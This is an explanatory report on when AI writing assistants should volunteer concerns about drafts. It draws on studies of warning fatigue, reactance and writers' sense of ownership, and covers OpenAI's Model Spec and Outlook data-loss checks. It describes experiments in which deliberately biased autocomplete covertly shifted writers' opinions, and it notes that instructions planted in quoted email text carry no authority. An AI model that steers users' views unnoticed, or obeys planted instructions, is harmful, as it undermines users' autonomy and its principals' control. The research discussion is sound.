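Pauses did worst, probably because they are ambiguous. Writers stop typing when they are stuck, but also when they are thinking hard about the next sentence. Selecting text is much closer to asking for help, since people usually select a passage to do something to it. The researchers didn't assign these moments at random, so timing may not explain the whole difference. People who select text may want more help at that point.

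When writers ignored a tag, they usually hadn't opened it, so they weren't judging the suggestion. Participants still rated the support 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness. They liked that the tags were small, stayed out of the main text and disappeared on their own. One participant complained of a partner that stayed silent at what would have been "a good time for one to like pop in".

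Participants had switched on all of these partners themselves, yet they ignored most of the tags. A manager who never asked for comments on arithmetic might ignore even more, or might pay more attention to a rare flag about £2,000 than to another idea from an "Evidence Partner". The study can't show which, because it included no wholly uninvited concerns. It also included no comments during continuous typing or before sending, and the researchers told participants to keep confidential work out of the system, which would exclude most emails like the manager's.

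Each suggestion began with an acknowledgement of what the writer seemed to be doing, followed by a question. For instance, the partner asked someone writing about elite tennis players how they might introduce an anecdote about a player's training. The acknowledgement reassured some participants that the partner had understood them, though one found it unnecessary. Participants generally preferred questions to instructions because questions left the decision to them.

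A question works badly when the writer doesn't know what is missing. One participant called this a problem of "unknown unknowns" and said, "you actually have to tell me what I missed". If the assistant asked "Are your figures consistent?" about the example email, the manager would have to repeat a sum that the assistant has already done, and a manager who feels sure of the figures might not check them.

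In *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) tested a system for story writers that offers up to three kinds of help after a short pause, using a quiet notification instead of a pop-up. Their first study, with 11 people, found benefits for exploring ideas but also tensions over timing and control. The researchers had earlier built a tool that asked writers whether they were stuck. Pilot users found frequent prompts distracting but forgot to report their difficulties when prompts were rare. The researchers settled on prompting after ten seconds of inactivity, twice the default pause in the diary study, so there doesn't seem to be an obvious right length.

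### Checks before sending

Figures that disagree while the writer is still typing may only be an unfinished sum. Suppose this happens in 100 drafts. In 60 the writer hasn't finished, in 20 the writer would catch the error on rereading, and in the other 20 the error would go out. An assistant that comments immediately makes 100 comments to catch those last 20 errors, while one that waits until the writer presses Send catches them with 20 comments. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is fairly general. A problem that remains at sending is more likely to be real, and a comment on it is more useful because the writer evidently isn't going to fix it unprompted.

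Sending is also hard to undo. The manager can correct a wrong price in a private document tomorrow, but if it has been emailed to Priya, she may already have approved it by then. Mutlu's lecture slides, *AI as Design Material*, list serious or permanent errors as a reason for software to wait. That makes sense when the software is acting, but when the writer is about to do something permanent, the same risk favours speaking first. The programmers Kuo and colleagues studied were most receptive just after a commit, when they could still change their code. The equivalent comment on an email has to come just before it is sent.

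Some problems depend on who will receive the email, and writers often decide that last. *Misdirected communications* (Osterman Research, 2025) reports that misdirected emails made up 21% of the data security incidents that organisations reported to the UK's Information Commissioner from October to December 2024, more than any other type. They were also the most common type of breach reported in Guernsey in early 2026, according to *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics*, a release from the island's data regulator, the ODPA. These figures exclude unreported mistakes.

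Outlook already has several such checks for accounts on Microsoft's Exchange servers. Microsoft's *Outlook MailTips Options* describes alerts, on by default, for actions such as replying to everyone on a long list or sending sensitive information outside the organisation. Outside developers can also write checks that run when someone presses Send, and Microsoft gives a missing attachment as an example.

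The developer of such a check chooses how firmly it can stop an email. Microsoft's *Handle OnMessageSend and OnAppointmentSend events in your Outlook add-in with Smart Alerts* recommends the strictest setting, "block", for cases where users must attach a sensitivity label before sending. If the checking software fails under this setting, the email can't be sent until the software works again, whereas the two milder settings offer "Send Anyway". Hard blocks therefore seem best kept for rules that software can check with certainty. A language model that flags a possible error in a sum shouldn't be able to stop the manager from sending a quote.

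A late check also has to be fast. Microsoft (2025) announced that new Outlook could hold an email until a data-protection check finished or a time limit expired. The feature was off by default. The partners in the diary study took about eight seconds to write a suggestion, which would feel slow to someone who had just pressed Send. A writing assistant can avoid most of this delay by checking the draft while the manager writes and delaying only the comment.

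The assistant needn't always hold its comment until the end. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied "bounded deferral", which means holding an alert until the user is free or a fixed deadline arrives. Among 113 of their colleagues, busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, so most alerts would wait only a minute or two. These alerts were about incoming messages, but the method suits email drafts well because sending is a natural deadline. Just as LookOut waited for people to finish reading, a writing assistant could wait for the end of a paragraph and, if no good moment comes, comment before the email is sent.

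By the time a late check runs, the writer feels finished and may click through whatever appears, and several problems may come up at once. Some problems also need to be raised earlier to save any work. Outlook's planned warning about answering an outdated email is useful before the writer composes a reply, and someone writing a long report would want to know on the first page that its main figure is wrong. Documents often have no Send button either, so the nearest equivalent is when the writer shares or exports the file.

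The possible suicide note is the clearest exception. The writer may never send it, and any delay could be dangerous, so the assistant should ask as soon as it has reason to. In that example, this is when the writer presses "Shorten".

### From a side mark to a dialogue box

The main forms of comment, from least to most intrusive, are a mark in the margin, a question, a plain statement with a reason, proposed wording, and a dialogue box that appears before the writer sends the text. This order mixes two kinds of intrusion: taking the writer's attention and doing part of the writing. Proposed wording does part of the writing, though it may take little attention. The dialogue box takes the most attention and needn't change the text.

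A side mark, such as an underline or one of the fading tags, suits small problems that can wait, like a clumsy phrase or a possible misspelling. It is a poor way to report the home address, because the address is in the quoted thread, below where the manager is working. Fading makes this worse, because if the tag disappears after 15 seconds, the assistant can't tell whether the manager rejected the comment or never saw it. Marks also accumulate, which is why the Writor tutor in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* limits its first round of feedback to five items and three pieces of praise, each linked to a highlighted passage.

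A question works well when the writer knows something the assistant doesn't, or needs to think something through. Asking "What would convince a reader who disagrees?" could help someone writing an essay. A question also suits the goodbye letter, because only the writer knows whether it is fiction.

For a slip, it is usually better to state the problem plainly and give the reason. "The schedule gives 28 March" includes the evidence, so the manager can check it in a few seconds. In Kuo and colleagues' study, suggestions came with a short explanation. Some programmers wanted more detail, and one wanted the explanation removed. For an email, one sentence of evidence seems a reasonable compromise.

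Proposed wording suits a problem with one obvious fix, or a writer who knows what they want to say but can't find the words. People are much more likely to act on it than on a comment. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) compared three ways of helping students who were drafting learning materials. Students used optional AI help for only 1% of drafts. When given written comments, they went straight to editing 18% of the time, and when given a list of suggestions, they picked at least one for 63% of drafts.

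Making more revisions doesn't necessarily improve a text. Participants in the diary study kept 84% of the text they had asked a partner to write. A manager offered a button marked "Change to £10,250" would probably press it, even if the mistake was in the testing fee. When a conflict has two plausible fixes, the assistant should state the conflict and let the writer choose. Proposed wording may also make the text feel less like the writer's own.

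An assistant should rarely use a dialogue box, because it blocks an action the writer has just decided to take. It suits problems that are serious, hard to undo and easy to overlook. In the example email, the wrong total, the date and the address could share one box, with a line for each. The remark about Martin doesn't belong there, since the manager wrote it deliberately. If the manager had already seen and dismissed a flag about the total, the assistant shouldn't include it in the box. If the manager had only ignored a fading tag, it would be fair to mention the total once more.

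### "Shorten this"

Timing a comment is easy when the request is narrow. The manager has stopped writing, pressed "Shorten" and is waiting to read the result, so a comment next to the new version interrupts very little. Deciding what to do with the £12,250 is harder.

If the assistant keeps the total and says nothing, it may both pass on the error and remove the only evidence of it. The list of prices is an obvious thing to cut, but neither the manager nor Priya could find the mistake in a version that reads "The second phase comes to £12,250". Keeping the prices and cutting the total would avoid a visible contradiction, but it would still misquote the job if the mistake was in the testing fee.

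Correcting the total to £10,250 without comment carries the same risk and also hides the change. Correcting it and adding a note is better, but the manager would have to read the note to learn that the price had changed, and someone in a hurry may copy the new version straight into an email.

The assistant should therefore leave the total and the three prices beside it unchanged and mention the mismatch. If the manager misses the note, the email is at least no less accurate than before. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend letting writing tools offer help unprompted but leaving the user to decide whether to change the document. OpenAI's Model Spec also warns its models against overstepping a request.

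The shortened email might read:

> Hi Priya,
>
> The second phase comes to £4,200 for design, £3,150 for installation and £2,900 for testing, so £12,250 in total. We will deliver everything by 14 March. The schedule is attached, and our thread about site access is below.

The assistant should put the comment outside the draft, for example in a panel above it. If the comment were in the draft, the manager might send the comment to Priya along with it.

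The assistant has also cut the apology and the remark about Martin. A manager who asked for a shorter email would reasonably want to know what was cut, so the assistant could add a note to the panel: "Removed: the apology for the delay and the remark about Martin". The manager then knows the insult is gone and can put it back, and the assistant hasn't criticised it. If the document is long and a list of cuts would be tedious, the assistant could mark the deletions in the text instead.

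One objection is that people choose a narrow request to avoid a review. Someone who shortens forty emails a day wouldn't want a lecture with each one. That is a good reason for the assistant to comment only on serious problems it comes across while doing the task. It has to read the prices to shorten the sentence, but it doesn't have to open the schedule. It could leave the date for a check before sending, when it has a better reason to compare the email with its attachment.

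### Two comments worded well and badly

The wording can still spoil a comment that comes at the right time. These are possible comments on the total and the home address.

| Fault | Good version | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong total | "The three items add up to £10,250, but the email gives £12,250. I haven't changed either." | "Great breakdown! You may want to double-check your pricing for consistency." |
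| Home address | "The quoted thread includes another customer's home address, which Priya will see." | "This email may contain sensitive information. Remove quoted text?" |

The bad comment on the total first praises the sentence that contains the mistake, then leaves the manager to find the mistake. It would also fit almost any email with prices, so the manager would soon learn to skip comments like it. The good version gives both figures and doesn't claim to know which part is wrong.

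The bad comment on the address doesn't identify the information or where it is, so the manager may assume it refers to the prices. Its button would also delete the site-access details that Priya needs. The good version could have one button that jumps to the address and another that removes only that line.

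## Effects of unsolicited comments on writers

Even a correct and well-timed comment helps Priya only if the manager acts on it. Writers can ignore a comment, resent it, or follow it without much thought, and an assistant that comments every day may gradually change what they write. Most experiments on these effects did not test an assistant that points out mistakes in an email, so their results apply here only indirectly.

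### Twitter's prompt to reconsider

In early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider offensive replies before posting them. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022), who all worked for Twitter at the time, report the results in *Reconsidering Tweets*. An algorithm scored replies for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. If a reply scored above a set threshold when someone pressed "Reply", a box showed them what they had written and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could edit the reply, delete it or post it unchanged. The researchers hoped to reach people in a "hot state", who write something in anger and regret it later.

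The experiment ran for six weeks and included 219,052 people who had written at least one such reply in English. Twitter showed the prompt to a randomly chosen half of them, at most twice a day. People in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the average of 6.20 in the unprompted group. The two groups sent about the same number of replies overall, so the prompt doesn't seem to have discouraged people from joining conversations.

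People sent 69% of prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The three researchers each compared the original and edited versions of 100 revised replies. They judged that 37% had become less offensive, 60% were equally offensive and 3% were more offensive.

| Outcome | Out of 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| Posted unchanged | 69 |
| Revised, but equally offensive | about 13 |
| Cancelled | 9 |
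| Revised and less offensive | about 8 |
| Revised and more offensive | fewer than 1 |

In 23% of the edited replies, the text stayed the same in substance, and in 18% the writer only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Twitter used the same algorithm to trigger the prompts and to count offensive replies. If asterisks lowered a reply's score, some of the 6.4% fall in offensive replies may have come from disguised swearing.

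About 17 of every 100 prompts led the writer to cancel the reply or send a milder one. The overall fall in offensive replies was smaller, probably because people saw only about two prompts each on average but sent about six offensive replies.

The prompt also seems to have affected what people wrote later. Compared with the unprompted group, 4.3% fewer people in the prompted group wrote a second reply that qualified for a prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. (The paper's discussion puts the second figure at 20%, but the counts in its table give 12.9%.) Other users' answers to the prompted replies were also slightly less offensive. But the two groups deleted about the same number of posted tweets. If the prompt had mainly caught messages that people would regret, the prompted group should have deleted fewer.

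People cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Those who triggered five or more prompts initially cancelled and revised replies about as often as everyone else, so the decline can't be explained only by frequent offenders ignoring prompts from the start. People may have got used to the prompts. They may also have started reconsidering replies before trying to send them, in which case the prompts would increasingly appear only for insults they fully intended. The researchers couldn't determine how much each explanation contributed.

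### From public insults to private email

The remark about Martin is the part of the example email most like an offensive tweet, because the manager chose the words. If the manager responded like a typical Twitter user, a comment would have about a one in six chance of improving the email. The earlier calculation used a guess of 20% for the chance that the manager would want to hear about the remark, and it showed that the assistant should say nothing. Twitter's result gives little reason to change that. Twitter also had a better reason to comment, because the insulted person was about to read the reply.

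The manager doesn't want to misquote the price, so the chance that they would act on a comment about the wrong total is probably far higher than one in six. Twitter's experiment didn't cover slips, so it can't show how much higher.

There are several reasons to expect different results in email, even for unkind remarks. One is that Twitter's algorithm picked out fairly extreme language. When Twitter asked reviewers about 1,929 replies that qualified for the prompt, most reviewers agreed that the reply was toxic for 95% of them. Reviewers would surely disagree more about a remark like "useless with anything involving numbers", so an assistant that questioned remarks this mild would raise more false alarms.

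The choices are different too, because someone on Twitter can abandon a reply to a stranger without consequence, while the manager has to send Priya a price. But the manager can delete one sentence and lose nothing important, which might make revisions more common than they were on Twitter. The manager also knows Priya, and the insult has no public audience.

The frequency of comments may matter most. During the six weeks, 63% of participants wrote only one reply that qualified for a prompt. But a manager who sends forty emails a day could see five comments before lunch, and Twitter users were least responsive to the fifth prompt.

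Instagram, Nextdoor, YouTube, Wikipedia, Pinterest and TikTok had introduced similar prompts by the time of the Twitter study, but according to Katsaros and colleagues, none had published detailed findings. People write for an audience on all of these platforms. Twitter tested only one version of its prompt, which didn't explain what was wrong with the reply, so a more specific comment might have worked better.

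### Warning fatigue

Warning fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing many of them. Hospitals have studied it for decades because their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drugs that interact. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

Overriding a warning isn't necessarily a mistake. A doctor may know about a drug interaction and have decided to monitor the patient, just as the manager may know how the remark about Martin sounds. But people who dismiss irrelevant warnings all day may start to dismiss important ones too.

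Sorting alerts by severity seems to make people more likely to act on them. In 2009, Paterno and colleagues compared two American hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One interrupted clinicians with every alert. The other blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted clinicians for moderate ones and displayed a note for the rest. Clinicians complied with 29% of the interrupting alerts at the hospital that sorted them and 10% at the one that didn't. For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% at the hospital that sorted them, where clinicians couldn't override them, and 34% at the other. The moderate alerts are better evidence, since clinicians at both hospitals could ignore them. They support having a writing assistant mark clumsy phrases quietly and interrupt with a box before sending only for problems like a wrong price.

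The evidence conflicts on whether people tire of warnings over time. New reminders kept their effect for months in the primary-care study discussed earlier, but Twitter users responded less each time a warning was repeated. One possible reason is that Twitter always showed the same box about the same kind of fault, while the reminders covered different patients and treatments. If so, an assistant can stay useful for years, but it shouldn't make the same comment about the same habit every week.

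Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing a prompt's wording and design from time to time so that people keep noticing it. These changes might recover some attention, but they don't make the comments more accurate. A manager who ignores comments about tone because nine out of ten were wrong is behaving sensibly, and a new colour or new wording would only get a few more people to read the comments until they found that most were still wrong.

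### Advice that backfires

People who are tired of warnings ignore them, but people who feel pushed may do the opposite of what a warning recommends. This second response is called reactance. A flag can provoke it by feeling like an attempt to control the writer, whether or not the flag counts as paternalistic. Reactance can even turn people against something they were about to do anyway. In an example from the psychologist Jack Brehm, who proposed the idea in 1966, a Mr Smith often plays golf on Sundays. One Sunday, his wife tells him he has to play because she wants him out of the house, and suddenly he would much rather potter in his workshop.

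Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, tested how people respond to advice they haven't asked for. In the first of four experiments, 130 students read about four possible granola bars and imagined choosing one. Bar C scored 9 out of 10 for taste and had 220 calories, while bar B scored 8 and had 365, so C was better on both counts. The students then read a recommendation for or against one of these two bars, either from *Health and Fitness* magazine or from someone who had taken part in a taste test at a shopping mall. They made a choice and rated, out of 10, how satisfied they were with the decision process and how difficult the choice had been.

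The mall shopper's opinion made no significant difference. The magazine's advice did, but in an odd direction.

| Magazine's advice | Students who chose C | Satisfaction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose C | 70.6% | 8.78 | 3.41 |
| Avoid C | 92.9% | 4.74 | 7.79 |
| Choose B | 86.7% | 6.19 | 6.50 |
| Avoid B | 70.6% | 8.10 | 3.00 |

Students were most likely to choose C when the magazine told them not to. They were also much less satisfied and found the choice harder. Fitzsimons and Lehmann conclude that people may deliberately go against unsolicited expert advice when it contradicts their first impressions.

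The groups were small, though. The percentages work out to 13 of 14 students choosing C when the magazine advised against it, and 12 of 17 when the magazine recommended it. The advice against C was also bad, since the students could see that C tasted better and had fewer calories. Some of them may have reacted to the quality of the advice more than to any threat to their freedom.

A newer web experiment with 955 people, reported in *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025), supports the two steps in the theory, in which advice first seems to threaten someone's freedom and the resulting reactance then shapes their response. The experiment tested this process rather than repeating the granola experiment, so it makes reactance to advice more credible but doesn't confirm that people choose the opposite of what they are advised.

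If the theory holds for writing, the risk depends on whether the writer already has a view. The manager has no attachment to £12,250 and can check the sum in a few seconds, so a comment on it gives them little to react against. A comment on the remark about Martin is much more likely to provoke reactance, because the manager wrote the remark on purpose. A manager who reads "Consider a more professional tone" might keep the sentence to make a point, or make it harsher, as a few Twitter users did. Brehm also found that reactance is stronger when a restriction seems aimed at the person, which is another reason for the assistant to write about the email and not about the manager.

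Unrequested help can also hurt by suggesting that someone can't do their job. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), Harari and Amir call this self-threat, an experience that challenges people's sense of themselves as good or successful. They asked American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking ChatGPT for help, while others imagined a pop-up message that began, "Hey, let me help you with this." The unrequested help felt more threatening, and people who felt more threatened were less willing to accept help or use the AI again, and expected it to be less useful.

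The first experiment, with 761 people, also included a human colleague. When people had asked for help, they found it more threatening from ChatGPT than from the colleague. In the second, with 571 people, some imagined that the AI offered to help and others that it helped automatically. The offer was not significantly less threatening. Offering to revise, rather than making an unrequested change, still protects the manager from a wrong price they never agreed to, but the offer may still hurt their pride.

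Imagining a pop-up is different from receiving one. A general offer to take over, such as "Let me help you with this", implies that the person is struggling before they have done anything wrong, while a comment on a specific fault, such as "The three items add up to £10,250", implies only that they have made one mistake. The specific comment would probably bother the writer less, particularly since the alternative is for Priya to find the error, but the experiments didn't compare the two.

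### Whose text it feels like

Writers may accept an unsolicited comment and still feel that the text is less their own. Researchers call the feeling that a text is "mine" psychological ownership. Writers who lack it may also feel less responsible for the text and check it less carefully.

One engineer who tried the story-writing system built by Yoshida and colleagues said that seeing unrequested ideas about a story's theme felt as if "my territory was invaded", but liked the system's suggestions about phrasing. Another engineer called the unrequested help "meddlesome" but was glad the system was thinking in the background, and described this as "a very selfish feeling".

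In one study, eleven people wrote one story with unrequested AI suggestions and another with AI help only when they typed a request. Their sense of ownership wasn't significantly lower with the unrequested suggestions. The researchers suggest that people found these easier to discard because they hadn't put any effort into asking for them. Someone who has taken the time to explain what they want may feel obliged to use the answer. With only eleven participants, however, the study could easily have missed a real drop in ownership. It also didn't include writing without AI, so it can't show how either kind of help compares with writing alone.

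*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) compared writing with and without AI. Its 176 participants wrote a business email by themselves, then a proposal and a cover letter, in varying order, with an assistant. The assistant suggested one sentence at a time, and only when the writer pressed a button. Participants felt less ownership of the assisted texts than of the email, by 1.03 points for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter on a seven-point scale. The assisted writing took less mental effort, and about 30% of its words came from the AI.

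The researchers recommend that assistants offer help only on request, because unrequested suggestions can interrupt writers and make them feel managed. Their study didn't test this advice, since writers requested every suggestion. If anything, the results show that writers can lose a sense of ownership even when they ask for help. Some of that loss may also come from differences between the two writing tasks, a partnership email and a cover letter.

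Together, the two studies suggest that a writer's sense of ownership depends less on who started the exchange than on whose words end up in the text. Flagging a concern should therefore do little harm, because it adds no words. Offering to revise is riskier, but the risk depends on what the revision replaces. The manager won't feel less like the author after accepting a corrected total, but might after accepting a new apology in someone else's style.

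The style of the suggestions also affects writers' sense of ownership. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon gave half of their participants suggestions based on samples of the participants' own writing. These people used slightly more AI text than the others, yet their ownership scores were 0.43 points higher. An assistant that proposes wording could therefore reduce the loss of ownership by imitating the writer, though it would have to read more of the writer's past messages. This remedy is somewhat uncomfortable because it makes writers feel that the assistant's words are their own.

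### Suggestions that change opinions

When people stop noticing which ideas came from a writing assistant, the assistant can influence what they think as well as how they write. The main evidence comes from studies of autocomplete, software that suggests the next words of a sentence.

In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them an assistant instructed to favour one side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), these people were twice as likely to write in agreement with the assistant, and most didn't notice that it was biased. Their answers to a later survey also shifted towards the assistant's side.

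Two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total, appeared in the journal *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes them in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some used an autocomplete tool that favoured testing, and some read a list of the tool's arguments and then wrote without the tool. On a five-point scale, those who used the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people with the tool never accepted any of its words, but their views shifted too.

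The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, only people with the biased tool moved towards its position. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

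The researchers biased these tools on purpose and measured opinions only in the short term. As Science News points out, the effect on writers' opinions may hardly matter in a routine email.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the influence works by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions with a biased assistant, and by analysing 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When a suggestion appeared, writers often stopped developing an idea they had just started in order to decide whether they agreed with the suggestion. One said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of a typical four-minute session. On average, writers took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner.

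The assistant mainly influenced which subjects people wrote about. People who received negative suggestions about social media wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people who received positive ones wrote more about staying connected. This was partly true even of the sentences they wrote themselves. Some people rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so it still determined their subject. Writers nevertheless felt in control because they could edit or delete anything, including words they had already accepted.

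### Concerns that sound neutral

An assistant that flags problems could steer writers even though it doesn't write the text for them and its comments sound like editing instead of opinion. Suppose someone is writing an article against the death penalty, and the assistant asks for evidence more readily than it would if the article were in favour. The writer adds sources, softens some claims and drops others. The article may improve, but it is now more cautious than one arguing the other side would be.

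Several findings from the autocomplete experiments suggest that comments like these could have a similar influence, although the experiments didn't test them. People's opinions shifted even when they accepted none of the suggested text. Most thought the biased tool was balanced, and a comment that never states a position would be even harder to recognise as biased. Bhat and colleagues also found that writers follow the topics an assistant raises, and flagging a concern raises a topic.

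Questions may be more persuasive than they seem. Participants in the diary study liked them for leaving the decision to the writer, but Bhat and colleagues point to research on self-persuasion, which finds that people are influenced more by arguments they produce themselves than by arguments others give them. "What would a victim's family say about this?" is worded neutrally, but it prompts an opponent of the death penalty to come up with the other side's best argument in their own words, while feeling free not to. That can improve an article, but it would be a problem if the assistant never asked supporters of the death penalty about people who had been wrongly convicted.

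Unsolicited comments may have a weaker effect than autocomplete. Reading the tool's arguments as a list swayed people less than writing with the tool did, and reading an occasional comment seems closer to reading a list. Autocomplete also appears at almost every pause, whereas a good assistant would comment only a few times in a document. Writers who feel pressured may also resist, as some of the interviewed writers did.

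Much may depend on whether people see the assistant as neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their minds. Some first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and this made it less persuasive. That seems to conflict with the failed warnings about autocomplete. People could probably tell that ChatGPT was arguing with them and knew what to resist, while autocomplete's suggestions appeared as the rest of their own sentence. A concern about a draft is somewhere in between, because it is visibly the assistant's comment but seems to be about the quality of the writing, which gives the writer little reason to be on guard.

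The risk therefore depends on what the comment is about. Pointing out that three items add up to £10,250, or that the schedule gives a different date, doesn't pass on a slant. Comments on tone, balance and missing evidence can pass on a slant, and they matter most in articles, speeches and policy documents. In those, an assistant could volunteer only what the writer can check, such as a misquoted statistic, and save its views on balance for writers who ask.

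## How developers, employers and writers set the rules

Four parties affect whether the project manager hears about the wrong total. The model's developer trains it to comment more or less readily. The software company builds the model into an email program and writes the hidden instructions that accompany each request. The employer's administrator switches features on or off and can add rules about what may leave the company. The project manager controls whatever settings remain and can tell the assistant what to do.

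Any one of several parties can usually prevent a writing assistant from raising a concern. The developer may have trained the model to stick to the task, the software company may have provided nowhere to display a concern, the administrator may have disabled the feature, or a manager may have turned it off and forgotten. When their instructions conflict, the outcome depends on whose take priority. OpenAI has published that order for its models.

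### Levels of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The version of 27 October 2025 lists five levels (OpenAI, 2025). In it, "developer" means a company that builds OpenAI's models into its own product, such as the maker of an email program.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
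|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec itself | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages to the model | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | The software company, plus some OpenAI defaults | OpenAI; the software company can also change the defaults |
| User | The writer, plus some OpenAI defaults | OpenAI and the software company; the writer can also change the defaults explicitly |
| Guideline | OpenAI defaults | The software company or the writer, even by implication |

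Quoted text and attachments have no authority by default. If an old message in an email thread contains an instruction for AI assistants not to comment on the email, the model should treat that instruction as information and not obey it.

The employer has no separate level of authority. An administrator's wishes would presumably reach the model through the software company's instructions, which outrank the manager's. OpenAI promises users of its consumer products that they can find out the important rules behind a model's behaviour. It encourages administrators of workplace ChatGPT subscriptions to do the same but doesn't require it, so employees may be subject to rules they can't read.

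OpenAI gives software companies a lot of freedom because it expects them to lose business if they restrict their users too much. That risk does little to protect the manager, whose employer chose the email program.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also adjusted some defaults and dropped most of the detailed guidance on style, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the announcement. The clauses and examples below are from the October 2025 text, so their wording or level may have changed.

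The Spec also describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and they don't always behave that way. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well they follow it. The Spec covers only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't govern Gemini in Gmail.

### What the Spec implies for "shorten this"

The clause closest to the manager's request is "Avoid overstepping", a user-level default. When someone asks a model to transform a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, the model should change only what they asked it to. If a person is there to read the reply, the model may point out that other changes are needed.

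OpenAI illustrates this with faulty code meant to find the smallest number in a list. The code starts from 0 and replaces it only when it finds something smaller, so a list containing 3, 5 and 8 gives the answer 0. The request is to add labels showing what type of data the code uses. In a chat, the model should add the labels, leave the fault in place and explain it underneath. But if a company's software has asked for only the modified code, the model should leave the fault in place without comment.

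The £12,250 is the same sort of fault, so the model's response depends largely on what the "Shorten" button sends to it. If the software pastes the reply straight into the draft, it probably sends a hidden instruction to return only the shortened text. A model following the Spec would then repeat the wrong total without mentioning the error, even though the manager is at the screen and could easily read a comment.

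The software company can avoid this by asking for two outputs, the new text and a list of concerns, and displaying the list in a panel. The output format determines whether the manager can find out about a £2,000 mistake. In a similar example from OpenAI, a coding app can't show ordinary replies but gives the model a separate function for asking the user a question.

OpenAI's guideline "Highlight possible misalignments" gives the model more reason to raise concerns when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals. The model should mention the conflict briefly and respectfully, then accept the user's decision. In OpenAI's example, a user who is fed up with missing promotions plans to quit tomorrow and wants a resignation letter. They have previously told the assistant that they are saving for a home and want a stable income. OpenAI prefers a reply that reminds them of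 this and suggests alternatives before drafting anything, and it counts simply writing the letter as a violation.

The example goes further than the guideline, because holding back the letter is more than a brief mention. The person may also have found another job since they last discussed their savings. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation".

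The two clauses conflict if the person has already written the letter and asks the assistant to shorten it. Under "Avoid overstepping", the model should shorten the letter and perhaps add a note. If it followed the resignation example, it would discuss the decision first. User-level defaults outrank guidelines, so the model should do the edit. It can add one sentence about the savings, which would satisfy the wording of both clauses, though not the example.

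"Don't be sycophantic" is less helpful for unsolicited concerns. In OpenAI's example, someone asks what the model thinks of their haiku. The good reply praises the poem and mentions that it doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern, while the bad reply only praises it. Because the manager, unlike the poet, didn't ask for an opinion, the clause gives the model little reason to volunteer criticism of the email, though it does count against calling the email "clear and professional".

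The honesty rules give a better reason to mention the total. By default, a model shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth, and OpenAI calls doing so lying by omission. The mismatch in the prices seems to qualify. But this rule is also a user-level default, so explicit instructions from the software company can override it. OpenAI doesn't say whether "return only the shortened text" is explicit enough, but the code example suggests it is.

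Neither the software company nor the employer can override the root rules on self-harm. The model should respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a credible risk to someone's life, even if the person hasn't said they intend to die. This applies to requests to transform text too, so the model should still respond supportively when someone clicks "Shorten" on a goodbye letter. The Spec can't determine whether a particular letter is real or fictional, so the model has to judge.

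OpenAI also gives an example of when to interrupt. A model watching a live video should say nothing when a cook walks away from a lit stove, and speak up if black smoke later comes from the pan. This rule covers only imminent physical danger, but a writing assistant should be similarly patient with an unfinished draft.

### Data-loss-prevention notices in Outlook

Employers were already checking outgoing email before language models arrived. Data-loss prevention, usually shortened to DLP, is software that looks for information an organisation doesn't want to leave it. In Outlook, Microsoft's version, called Purview, works roughly like this:

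1. An administrator writes a rule that defines what to look for, such as files with a confidentiality label, and what to do about it. Microsoft's *Get started with oversharing pop ups* describes rules that check an email before it goes out.
2. Microsoft's online services compare the message with the rules in real time, so a sender who is offline may see no notice, according to Microsoft.
3. If something matches, the sender sees a "policy tip", which is a short notice about the content, or a pop-up. In new Outlook, a pop-up can warn the sender, let them override the rule or block the email (Microsoft offers these pop-ups only with its E5 subscription).
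4. Where the rule allows an override, the sender may have to type a reason first.
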